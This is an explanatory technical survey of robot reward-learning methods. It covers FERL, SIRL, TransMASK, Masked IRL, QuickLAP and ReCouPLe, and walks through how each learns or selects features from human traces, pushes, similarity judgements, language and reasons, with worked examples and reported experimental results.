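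In one of the six tests, the laptop was somewhere it had never been in training. For this feature, the expert varied the laptop's position between traces so that the network could learn to follow the laptop instead of a fixed spot on the table. Varying the position can prevent the fault that Lourenço's method repairs, but it takes more work, as the expert recorded 40 traces for this test and 20 for the ordinary laptop feature.

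Feature learning can also pick up spurious correlations, as often happened when networks were trained on the full description of the arm and objects, which has 97 numbers, many of them redundant. The researchers reduced the input to 27 positions and 9 numbers for the hand's orientation. Even then, using positions and orientation together made the personal-space and moved-laptop features significantly worse, so the main results use only positions or only orientation for each feature.

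A robot in a home would have to choose the group itself or ask. The researchers tried briefly training a network on each group with half the traces, then keeping the group whose network better predicted the other half. This method chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. For the feature involving two objects, reducing the input further, from 27 positions to the 9 that mattered, let the network learn the finer detail it had missed.

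### Comparison with end-to-end learning

The researchers then tested whether a taught feature leads to a better reward than learning end to end from demonstrations. In each of three tasks on the real arm, the robot knew two features and lacked a third, which was distance to the laptop, height above the table or personal space, depending on the task. One of the known features, the angle of the cup, was irrelevant and had a true weight of zero.

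FERL received up to 10 traces of the missing feature and a push. The alternative method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, trained a neural network to give high rewards to up to 10 expert demonstrations. This network also received the known features, and its demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states each, compared with 39 per trace in the original paper.

FERL learned a reward closer to the true one than the end-to-end method did with every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces increased, while the end-to-end method showed no such trend and was much more sensitive to which demonstrations it received. When the robot planned paths between 100 pairs of positions, FERL's paths also scored better on the true reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001).

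These F statistics imply that, after allowing for the other factors, the choice of method accounted for about 36% of the variance in reward error but only about 2% of the variance in path quality. A more accurate reward therefore made a clear but much smaller difference to what the robot did. The end-to-end method might also catch up if it were given more demonstrations.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* adds a harder test, in which the robot starts with no features and the person teaches all of them. For a reward with three features, FERL used up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, and the end-to-end method used up to 30 demonstrations. With expert teaching, FERL again learned more accurate rewards (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). But the two methods produced equally good paths when the reward depended only on height above the table. A feature that simple is easy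 to learn from demonstrations, so teaching it separately has little benefit.

### Teachers who aren't experts

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught the table, laptop and personal-space features in a simulator by dragging the robot's arm with a cursor. They first practised on another feature and saw what the robot had learned from their traces. Each person gave 10 traces per feature.

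The participants' features were much better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly different from expert features (p = 0.0964). With 12 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two groups taught equally well. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but had trouble making them with a mouse.

These features were good enough to help when the robot was missing only one. FERL combined each person's feature with expert pushes and learned more accurate rewards than the end-to-end method (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001), even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real arm. When the robot had to build the whole reward from features taught by non-experts, FERL had no significant advantage. The researchers partly attribute this to the simulator, and the test conditions favoured the end-to-end method, but each additional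 taught feature can also add errors to the reward.

A robot therefore needs a way to reject a bad feature. The researchers suggest adding the new feature and checking whether it explains the person's original input, or showing the person what the robot has learned. The participants' judgement may also help, because those who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = 0.001).

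The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the experiment didn't test whether people can identify a missing one. A person who objects to a robot's movement may find it hard to say why. Even if they know that it makes them uncomfortable, "comfort" is hard to express as a path from high to low values. Rules with sharp boundaries may also be awkward to teach this way.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

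*SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need to teach features separately. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two most similar, and a neural network learns a whole set of features from many such answers.

For example, one path might pass the laptop on the left and another on the right, both low and at a safe distance. A third might stay close to the first for most of the way but go over the laptop. If the person groups the first two together, the network learns to treat passing on either side as similar and passing over the laptop as different, without the person having to mention laptops.

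The network turns each trajectory ξ into a short list of numbers φ(ξ), and the distance between two trajectories is d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖². If the person groups A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0).

The margin α sets how much further away C has to be. Suppose α is 1 and the network describes each trajectory with one number, 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. The first term is max(1 − 2.25 + 1, 0) = 0, but the second is max(1 − 0.25 + 1, 0) = 1.75, because C is too close to B. If training moves C to 3, both terms are zero.

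The robot then learns a reward from preferences in the usual way, using φ(ξ) as its features. It can reuse these features when the person's preferences change or when someone else uses the robot. Preferences are less suitable for learning the features, because they reflect one task. If the cup is empty, the robot may learn nothing about the laptop from the person's choices, although the person might still notice that one path passes closer to it than another.

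### Tests of SIRL

In simulation, Bobu, Liu and colleagues compared SIRL with several other ways of obtaining features. One network learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input. Others learned from the preferences of 1, 10 or 50 simulated people, and another kept its random initial weights. The simulated person's true representation had four features. In the harder environment, which used a seven-jointed arm, each trajectory had 2,037 numbers.

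With 1,000 answers, SIRL's features predicted the true ones better than any alternative, and they led to more accurate rewards for 20 new sets of preferences. With only 100 answers, SIRL had no advantage in learning rewards on the arm. The untrained network often did better than those trained on preferences. Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest that preference training had picked up features that were merely correlated with the training rewards, which was worse than starting from scratch.

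The user study used a simpler version of the arm task with two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. Ten people answered 100 similarity questions each, and all 1,000 answers trained one shared network. Each person then answered 100 preference questions for a scenario such as smoke in the kitchen, where the robot should stay high above the table.

SIRL's features predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's did (p < 0.0001). They also improved predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025). The improvement was almost the same when the researchers left a person's similarity answers out of the training (p = 0.043), so a new user may benefit from features that other people taught.

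The effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. If one path matches in height and another in distance to the laptop, a person has to decide which feature matters more to choose the more similar path. Similarity answers may still reflect some of the person's current preferences.

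The study also doesn't show whether SIRL can discover features that nobody has named, because the researchers described the two relevant features to participants beforehand. They acknowledge that this nearly engineered people's representations. In this study they compared SIRL only with the untrained network, so the results don't show whether real people would get better results from similarity questions than from traces or demonstrations.

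Another drawback is that the features SIRL learns are unlabeled. The study found slight signs that the network had mixed height with distance to the laptop. A robot with such features might learn the right reward but struggle to tell the person which aspect of the task it was unsure about.

### What each method costs the person

In their review, Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that more structured representations are better aligned with people's but always take more human effort. The methods here differ in how much input people gave and in what they needed to know:

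| Method | Input in the experiments | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an old feature with its object | One push | What they want to correct |
| FERL, one missing feature | Up to 10 traces and a push | Which feature is missing and how to vary it |
| FERL, three features from scratch | Up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations | Every relevant feature |
| End-to-end learning, three features | Up to 30 demonstrations | How to do the task well |
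| SIRL | 1,000 similarity answers from ten people, then 70 training preferences per person | Which movements seem alike |

Repairing an existing feature takes by far the least effort, but it can't add a missing one. Traces are efficient for a person who can name the problem. SIRL needs many more answers, but each is only a choice between trajectories on a screen, and many users can share the work.

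In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model writes features without needing traces. However, a description such as "keep a comfortable distance" doesn't specify the distance, while a person giving a trace shows it by where they stop.

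## Selecting the features that matter for a task

A household robot may have been taught features for height, tilt, laptops, fruit bowls and people, but carrying a full cup past a laptop depends on only two or three of them. Feature subset selection means choosing which features can influence learning for a given task, usually with a mask that switches off the others.

The robot can't find the best mask by trying them all, because d features give 2ᵈ subsets. To test a subset, it has to learn weights, plan a movement or train a policy, and get a judgement of the result. If each test took a minute, 5 features would take about half an hour, 20 would take two years, and 30 would take about 2,000 years. One demonstration also fits many subsets equally well, so a person's guidance contains too little information to choose among them. De Haan's mask search for imitation policies avoided training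 a separate policy for each mask, but it still needed a score for every trial run.

Unlike keeping every feature, selecting features can recreate the missing-feature fault, because the mask may switch off a relevant feature, even one the robot has learned perfectly. If the mask omits tilt, for example, the robot will misread a push that turns the cup upright, just as the robot without a tilt feature did in the experiments by Bobu and colleagues.

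### Five features, a correct mask and a wrong one

In this extension of the toy example, a fruit bowl stands right beside the laptop, and the robot also has a feature that rises when the cup comes close to the person.

| Route | Movement | Height | Laptop | Bowl | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Past its edge | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Around it | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

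The person's weights are −0.1 for movement, −0.2 for height, −1 for the laptop and 0 for the rest, so the routes score −3.8, −3.0 and −2.2. Suppose the robot is given these scores and the movement weight, and fits the other weights and a constant by least squares. If several sets of weights fit equally well, it uses the set with the smallest weights.

The robot then moves to a second room, where the direct route again passes over the laptop. The direct route has totals of 10 for movement, 3 for height and 2 for the laptop. The detour passes the bowl and has to clear a stack of books, so its totals are 16 for movement, 5 for height and 2 for the bowl. The person would score the direct route −3.6 and the detour −2.6.

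| Features kept | Height weight | Laptop weight | Bowl weight | Person weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −3.1 |
| Movement, height, laptop | −0.2 | −1 | off | off | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| Movement, height | −1.7 | off | off | off | −6.1 | −10.1 |

Only the robot with the correct mask takes the detour. Without a mask, the robot splits the weight that belongs to the laptop between the laptop and the bowl, and it also learns a small reward for bringing coffee close to the person. With the wrong mask, the robot attributes the person's concern for the laptop to height, and it prefers the route over the laptop by a much wider margin than the unmasked robot does. Scores from more rooms, with the bowl in different places, would help the unmasked robot correct its weights, but the robot with the wrong mask can only adjust its weight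 on height.

### Choosing one feature for each correction

A simple way to select features is to assume that each time a person pushes the robot to correct it, the push concerns only one feature. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this in a 2018 paper on learning from physical corrections. According to the abstract, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), real users' corrections aren't optimal and don't isolate exactly what the users want to change.

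The rule, which an earlier section introduced as a remedy for unintended learning, updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Losey and colleagues, the same team, derive it from a model of the person. If the person wants to change weight i, an ideal push would alter the feature totals in the direction Jᵢ, which is how the totals of the robot's best path change as that weight changes. For an imperfect push that changes the totals by ΔΦ, the model is

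P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|),

and the robot picks the i that makes this largest. Computing Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The product then reduces to the change in feature i, and the largest change wins. This works only if the features have comparable scales, so the researchers normalise them first.

They tested the rule on a real arm with 12 people, each of whom also taught a robot that updated every weight. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table shows how one-at-a-time learning compared:

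| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Cup height on the final learned path | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |

One-at-a-time learning also made fewer updates in the wrong direction for both weights, but it had no significant overall effect on the regret of the movement the arm carried out during the task. The results are therefore good evidence that the rule reduces unintended learning, and weaker evidence that it improves the robot's behaviour while the person is still teaching it. The researchers had also told participants how each robot interpreted their pushes. Someone who knows that the robot updates only one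 weight at a time can fix the height first and the angle afterwards, but a person at home may not know to do this.

The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If a push meant to lower the cup changes the normalised height by 0.2 and the tilt by 0.3, the robot updates only the tilt weight. Updating every weight would at least have changed the height weight in the right direction. The robot chooses again at the next push, which limits the error.

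### Selecting features from demonstrations

If the robot has a batch of demonstrations, it can look for features that help to explain them. A common statistical method adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the fitting error. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features on the same scale, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ and sets any weight with an absolute value below λ to zero. If the unpenalised weights are −1 for the laptop, −0.2 for height and 0.05 for the bowl, a λ of 0.1 gives −0.9, −0.1 and 0, which removes only the bowl. A λ of 0.3 also removes height, because the penalty removes small weights whether they reflect a mild preference or chance patterns in the data. With correlated features, the penalty can remove the relevant one, as it did in the earlier example with the red box.

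Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank features before learning any weights. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for learning a reward from demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

1. List candidate features: every number in the state, every square and every product of two numbers. A state of d numbers gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, so 19 numbers give 209. A robot that matches the experts' averages on all these features also matches the mean and covariance of the states they visited.
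2. Estimate how probable each demonstration is, by multiplying together how common its states are in the whole dataset. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is its reward minus a constant, so this estimate stands in for the unknown reward.
3. For each candidate on its own, compute an F statistic, which measures how well the feature's total predicts the logarithm from step 2. Keep the candidates with the highest values.
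4. Learn weights for those features in the usual way.

For 209 candidates, the method needs 209 tests instead of the roughly 10⁶³ needed to try every subset. The researchers applied it to three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and raising a two-link arm called Acrobot. They trained a policy on each learned reward and scored it with the true one, where higher is better:

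| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Chosen by F statistic | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

Selecting features made a large difference in CartPole. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations spoiled the reward based on all the candidate features. In the other two tasks, keeping all the candidates worked about as well as selecting among them. The hand-picked features failed in two tasks even after repeated attempts to improve them, which shows that the relevant features can be hard to guess even in a simple system.

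A robot can't use the F statistic to distinguish a cause from a correlate. For a single feature, the statistic equals r²(n − 2)/(1 − r²), where r is the feature's correlation with the estimate from step 2 and n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose that, over 200 demonstrations, r is 0.5 for the laptop feature and 0.6 for the bowl beside it. The statistics are 66 and 111, so the robot ranks the bowl above the laptop, even if the laptop is the cause and the bowl only a correlate. Testing features one at a time also misses any that are informative only in combination.

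Good demonstrations can hide a relevant feature. If every expert keeps the cup well clear of the laptop, the laptop feature is zero in every demonstration and doesn't correlate with anything, so the method would drop it.

### TransMASK

*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) lets a policy learn its own mask while it learns to copy an expert. The argument uses the Jacobian of the expert's policy, a matrix in which each entry shows how much one part of the action changes when one input increases slightly. Each column corresponds to one input. If the expert ignores the colour of the table, the column for colour contains only zeros, and the same column should be zero for a robot that has learned the task properly.

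The method multiplies the state s by a square matrix M and passes the result, z = Ms, to the policy. The robot isn't told in advance which columns of M should be empty, so the method requires the entries in each row to be positive and add up to 1. Giving one input more weight therefore leaves less for the others. M is the same in every state. Training minimises only the usual error between the robot's actions and the expert's, and the gradient of that error adjusts both M and the policy.

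Parekh and colleagues illustrate the idea with two inputs, s₁ and s₂ = s₁ + ε, where ε is random noise and the expert uses only s₁. Suppose the expert's action equals s₁ and the policy simply outputs z. If the mask gives s₁ a weight of w, then

z = w·s₁ + (1 − w)(s₁ + ε) = s₁ + (1 − w)ε,

and the average squared error is (1 − w)²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The error reaches zero only when w is 1, so training favours the input that the expert actually uses. But if σ is zero, the two inputs are identical in training and every value of w fits perfectly. The competition therefore helps when the correlation is imperfect, and can't resolve a perfect one. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that in small datasets the mask may keep irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the actions.

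They trained policies for three simulated tasks (picking up a block, pushing one, and rotating a Rubik's cube) with 100 to 150 demonstrations each. The inputs included camera features, the state of the arm, and boxes marking each object's position in the image. Four similar objects served as distractors. They tested the policies in the training scene and in one with a different table, different lighting and different-looking blocks.

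In the training scene, TransMASK outperformed plain cloning and three methods that learn compact representations. In the changed scene, every method's performance fell by at least 45%. TransMASK still did best in every comparison but one, where it was slightly, but not significantly, worse than a method called CLASS. Two of the alternatives, including CLASS, had the advantage of training data from both scenes.

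The real-arm tests used 20 to 25 demonstrations per task and changed the scene by putting a white sheet over the table. In the changed scene, TransMASK clearly outperformed plain cloning but was only slightly better than CLASS. For changed conditions, the paper reports a gain of at least 30% in its abstract but about 9% in its introduction.

The learned masks mostly kept the arm's state and the boxes for the target object, and suppressed the background. They only partly suppressed the camera features, which Parekh and colleagues think explains much of the drop in the changed simulated scene. A camera feature can mix an object's position with the lighting, the same problem that limited de Haan's masks. The mask also can't change during a task, so if the laptop matters only while the cup is full, the robot has to keep the laptop feature throughout and let the policy learn when to use it.

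### Asking the person what is irrelevant

A person may know that the colour of a mug doesn't matter without knowing that the robot has been relying on it. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng and colleagues (2023) show the person a counterfactual, an altered version of the situation in which the robot failed. Suppose the robot learned to carry white mugs and fails with a red one. The method shows the person the same scene with a white mug, where the robot would have succeeded. The person can then see that colour caused the failure and mark it as irrelevant.

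The robot then creates copies of its demonstrations that vary the irrelevant aspect but keep the actions the same. If each of ten demonstrations is reproduced in four colours, the new dataset has 40, and colour no longer predicts the movement. This removes even a perfect correlation, which statistics on the original demonstrations could not do. The method also allows for differences between people, since someone who keeps the red mug for guests may say that colour matters.

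A mistaken answer here could do more harm than switching off a feature. If the person marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the robot will generate demonstrations in which the cup passes over the laptop, and learn that this is good behaviour. The person must also recognise the relevant difference in the counterfactual, which is easier when it is the colour of a mug than when it is a centimetre of clearance.

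### Asking a language model

People usually mention what matters when they describe a task, so a language model may be able to produce the mask from their words. In earlier work on language-guided state abstraction, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a description of the task and had it select the parts of the scene that matter. The robot then learned from demonstrations that kept only those parts.

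Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply the idea to rewards and add a way to handle vague instructions. Their robot learns one reward network for many preferences, with the instruction as an extra input. Training works as follows:

1. The person demonstrates a movement and gives an instruction, such as "Stay away".
2. If the instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person kept further from the laptop than the shortest path does, the model can rewrite the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". If more than one reading fits, it returns them all as extra training examples.
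3. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the 19 numbers in the robot's state, which describe the position and orientation of the hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. It marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For this instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.
4. The network learns to give the demonstrations a high reward. At the same time, the robot adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward.

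The full loss is

loss = demonstration loss + λ·E[Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ)·|r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|],

where E is an average over the training examples, mⱼ is the mask's value for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s after adding noise to that number alone. For a linear reward with noise between 0 and 1, the change is the noise times the absolute weight, which averages half the absolute weight. The masking loss is then a sparse penalty like the one above, except that it applies only to the inputs that the language model considers irrelevant. It can therefore remove the bowl without weakening a mild preference about height.

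The test task was handing over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Simulated people cared about up to five features: distance to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature's weight could be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case with no preference. The robot first learned from 40 preferences and then trained briefly on 30 new ones. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the reward was higher for the better of two unseen trajectories.

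The main baseline was a network that received the same instructions and demonstrations but no mask. Masked IRL performed as well or up to 15% better throughout, and the baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. Instructions alone therefore do not make the robot ignore everything they leave out.

The masks contained errors, which the researchers measured using six preferences that each depended on a single feature. Precision is the fraction of the numbers a mask kept that were relevant, and recall is the fraction of the relevant numbers that it kept.

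| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |

Recall matters more for safety, since every relevant number a mask leaves out is a missing feature. With clear instructions, the model kept all the relevant numbers, although about a fifth of what it kept was unnecessary. With vague instructions, it dropped about 9% of the relevant numbers. Clarifying the vague instructions made the masks more selective but didn't improve recall, which was slightly lower, by about as much as the experimental error. The correct instruction was among the clarified ones 76.4% of the time.

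Clarifying the instructions still improved the learned rewards on new preferences. Masked IRL trained with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the unmasked network trained on the vague ones.

The researchers also trained and tested rewards with 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. They used each reward to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories and measured the regret. Regret was 44.8% lower with masks from the language model than without masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. This is an easier test than the ones that revealed flaws in the rewards in Tien's study, because the robot couldn't search for new trajectories that exploited an error in the reward.

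### Language alongside a push

A language model can also choose which feature weights a single push may change. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines a push with what the person says while giving it. One language model marks the relevant features, and another estimates how much each weight should change and how certain that estimate is.

Without the second model, the update is

θᵢ,new = θᵢ,old + α(mᵢ + ε)(change in feature i),

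where ε is a small constant that prevents the mask from freezing a weight completely. In the first example of a push, the person moved the cup around the laptop, which lowered the height total by 1 and the laptop total by 2. Suppose they also say "careful with my laptop", α is 0.2 and ε is 0.01. The laptop weight goes from 0 to −0.404, and the height weight moves only from −0.2 to −0.202. The ordinary update had doubled the height weight to −0.4.

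The full method averages this update with the change that the second model proposes, giving most of the weight to the proposal when that model is confident and to the push when it isn't.

The mask alone gave mixed results in simulation. For a robot arm avoiding an obstacle, it reduced the error in the learned weights only from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method reduced it to 0.044. In a driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, the mask reduced the error from 0.594 to 0.303, and the full method reduced it to 0.076. A mask shows which weights should change but not by how much, and the person may have pushed too gently or in an awkward direction.

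Abi Nader and colleagues then had 15 non-experts teach a simulated car with a steering wheel and speech. The full method's error was 0.46, compared with 0.58 for pushes alone (p = 0.040) and 0.57 when the update used only the language models' output (p = 0.015). Participants also preferred the full method. When some of them said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any of the robot's features, the method relied more on their steering. The study didn't include the mask-only version, so it doesn't show how much masking itself helps real users. Speech recognition and the language models took about 3 to 6 seconds per correction, which is slow when the correction is urgent, as when a cup is about to tip over a laptop.

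### Removing features or penalising them

The simplest way to apply a mask is to set the irrelevant inputs to zero. Masked IRL instead penalizes the robot for using them. The choice matters most when the mask is wrong. In the simulated mug task, zeroing inputs worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, particularly as the number of demonstrations increased. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a robot can't learn from relevant inputs once a mask has zeroed them. The penalty worked well with both kinds of mask.

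The five-feature example shows why. Suppose the mask wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, and the robot adds λ times the absolute laptop weight to half the sum of squared errors. (The bowl and person features stay off.) For λ below 0.5, the fitted weights are

laptop: −(1 − 2λ), height: −(0.2 + 3λ).

With a λ of 0.05, these are −0.9 and −0.35, and the robot still takes the detour in the second room. When λ is above 0.1, the robot goes over the laptop, and from 0.5 upwards the laptop weight is zero, as if the mask had removed the feature. If the person scores each route ten times, the squared errors add up while the penalty keeps the same λ, so the robot still takes the detour with a λ of up to 1. More scores cannot restore a feature that the mask has removed.

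A penalty can also be enough when the mask is right. In the first room, the laptop and bowl features have identical values on every route, so the data don't favour either one. Even a tiny penalty on the bowl moves all the weight to the laptop. But if the mask wrongly penalises the laptop instead, the same penalty moves all the weight to the bowl. A soft penalty therefore protects the robot from a bad mask only where the guidance distinguishes the features.

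A robot can recover more easily from switching off a relevant feature than from never having had it, because it can switch the feature back on. If its confidence is low with only the features left on but high with the full set, this suggests that it switched off a feature it needs. The robot can then restore the feature that explains the person's pushes, or ask the person about it by name.

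## Feedback that separates relevant from irrelevant features

Instead of choosing a mask before it learns, a robot can ask for guidance in which relevant and irrelevant features don't change together. In the earlier example of the large red box and the small blue one, the person's answers fixed only the sum of the weights on size and redness, θ_S + θ_C = k. A person can supply the missing information in several ways:

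- They give a reason, such as "because it's larger". If redness played no part in the choice, θ_C is 0.
- They edit the scene so that one thing changes and the rest stays the same. If they replace the large red box with a small red one and then object, the objection must concern size.
- They report a tie between a red box and a blue box of the same size. Equal scores again mean that θ_C is 0.

An ordinary preference for a large blue box over a small red one is less informative. If the person never errs, it shows only that θ_S is greater than θ_C.

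### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two options they prefer, which option they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to their choice. They assume that people mention every feature that matters, so the robot treats any feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that comparison.

The robot then makes new training pairs by swapping the values of the irrelevant features and keeping the person's answer. If the person chose the large red box because of its size, the robot adds a pair in which a large blue box beats a small red one. Only a redness weight of 0 fits both kinds of pair, as with the occasional large blue boxes in the earlier example. If the person leaves out m features, swapping every combination of them turns one answer into 2ᵐ pairs.

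Peng and colleagues tested this with simulated people choosing mushrooms that had six features, such as colour and smell. The robot needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also outperformed ordinary preference learning on a flight-booking task, in which GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

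They then divided 36 people into three equal groups. The first only chose between mushrooms, the second also compared the features, and the third compared the features and described what mattered. The descriptions again helped the robot learn, especially when few features mattered. Compared with the first group, the second found the task harder (p = 0.02) and took longer (p = 0.03), while the third showed no significant increase in difficulty (p = 0.43) or time (p = 0.41).

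That result is surprising because the people who gave descriptions answered the feature questions too. With 12 people per group, chance differences between the groups could explain it. The participants were also following written scoring rules instead of their own tastes, so they could look up the correct reason.

### Using a reason as a direction

A network that learns from camera images has no separate value for size that a program could swap. Hwang and colleagues address this with ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning). Masked IRL uses an instruction to select from a list of known inputs, whereas ReCouPLe uses a reason to divide up features that the network learns for itself:

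1. The network turns a trajectory τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ). A language model, which stays unchanged during training, turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length, t and g. The reward is φ(τ)·t.
2. The robot splits φ(τ) into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it: φ∥ = (φ·g / ‖g‖²)g and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.
3. The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·t and r⊥ = φ⊥·t.
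4. Training adjusts φ so that r∥ accounts for the person's choice and r⊥ doesn't.

For example, let g be (1, 0) and t be (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the network maps the preferred trajectory to (3, 2) and the other to (1, 1). The reason part of the reward is 2.4 for the preferred trajectory and 0.8 for the other, a difference Δ∥ of 1.6. The remainders are 1.2 and 0.6, a difference Δ⊥ of 0.6.

Let σ(x) be 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward difference of x. The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

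- **Reason loss:** −log σ(Δ∥), the usual preference loss applied only to the reason part. It is 0.18 in the example.
- **Consistency loss:** in the strict version, Δ⊥², which is 0.36 here and reaches zero only when the remainders are equal. A looser version uses −log σ(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) − log σ(Δ∥ + Δ⊥), which allows the remainders to differ but favours a larger difference in the reason part.
- **Ratio penalty:** max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − c), where ε is a tiny constant and c is the largest share of the reward that the reason part may take. It stops the network from putting the whole reward into that part.

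None of these terms identifies which of the network's inputs is size. If the larger cube were always red, the network could encode redness along g and still fit the data. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red in the pick-up and pull tasks and blue in the push and place tasks. The reason "the cube is larger" gives the same direction in every task even though the cube's color changes, so redness is a poor candidate for that direction.

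### Results with swapped colours

The table shows the percentage of trajectory pairs that each learned reward ranked correctly after the researchers swapped the colours. The state results come from training on two tasks and the image results from training on four, except in the row for training on one task at a time.

| Method | State: pick | State: place | Images: pick | Images: push | Images: place | Images: pull |
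|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task at a time | 54 | 83 | 17 | 61 | 46 | 5 |
| Preferences, tasks together | 60 | 82 | 53 | 87 | 83 | 59 |
| Preferences and a separate score for the reason | 62 | 80 | 81 | 97 | 95 | 83 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82 | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63 | 81 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

The method with a separate score for the reason adapts Peng's approach but omits the swapped pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how well swapping would work if the features were available.

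ReCouPLe's advantage was much smaller with state input and four tasks. The strict version averaged 88%, compared with 86% for preferences alone, but did worse on pulling. Without the consistency loss, the average with four tasks fell to 75%, below that of preferences alone.

The method still worked well when reasons were missing or reworded. On the picking task with state input and two training tasks, the strict version was still 78% accurate when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% when the reasons used 16 different wordings. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised accuracy to 91%.

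The looser version did better when the reasons varied. In another test, background colour predicted the preferred trajectory in two pushing tasks, and each comparison came with one of several reasons. With the backgrounds swapped, the looser version scored 79% and 90%, the strict version 71% and 76%, and preferences from a single task 23% and 11%.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the reward transferred to a new task. They trained on pushing, pushing around a wall, and picking and placing around a wall, then tested on picking and placing without a wall. The strict version of ReCouPLe ranked 66% of pairs correctly and the looser version 63%, compared with 55% for preferences alone. They then scored recorded trajectories with each reward and trained policies on the scored trajectories. Both versions of ReCouPLe led to better policies than the alternatives, by up to a factor of two.

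A program supplied all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. For the cubes, the reason was always true. For the transfer test, the program compared the two trajectories on each component of the true reward, such as grasping or avoiding a collision. It then picked one component at random as the reason, with a probability that rose exponentially with the preferred trajectory's advantage on that component. The reason could occasionally be minor or wrong, but never vague or made up afterwards. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and that they tested ReCouPLe only in simulation.

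### Moving the objects instead of the robot

People can't always say what bothers them about a robot's movement, and pushing the robot changes many features at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot instead repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable.

In the earlier example with a fruit bowl beside the laptop, sending the arm around both objects lowers the laptop and bowl totals by 2 each. Moving only the laptop out of the way lowers the laptop total by 2 and leaves the bowl total unchanged.

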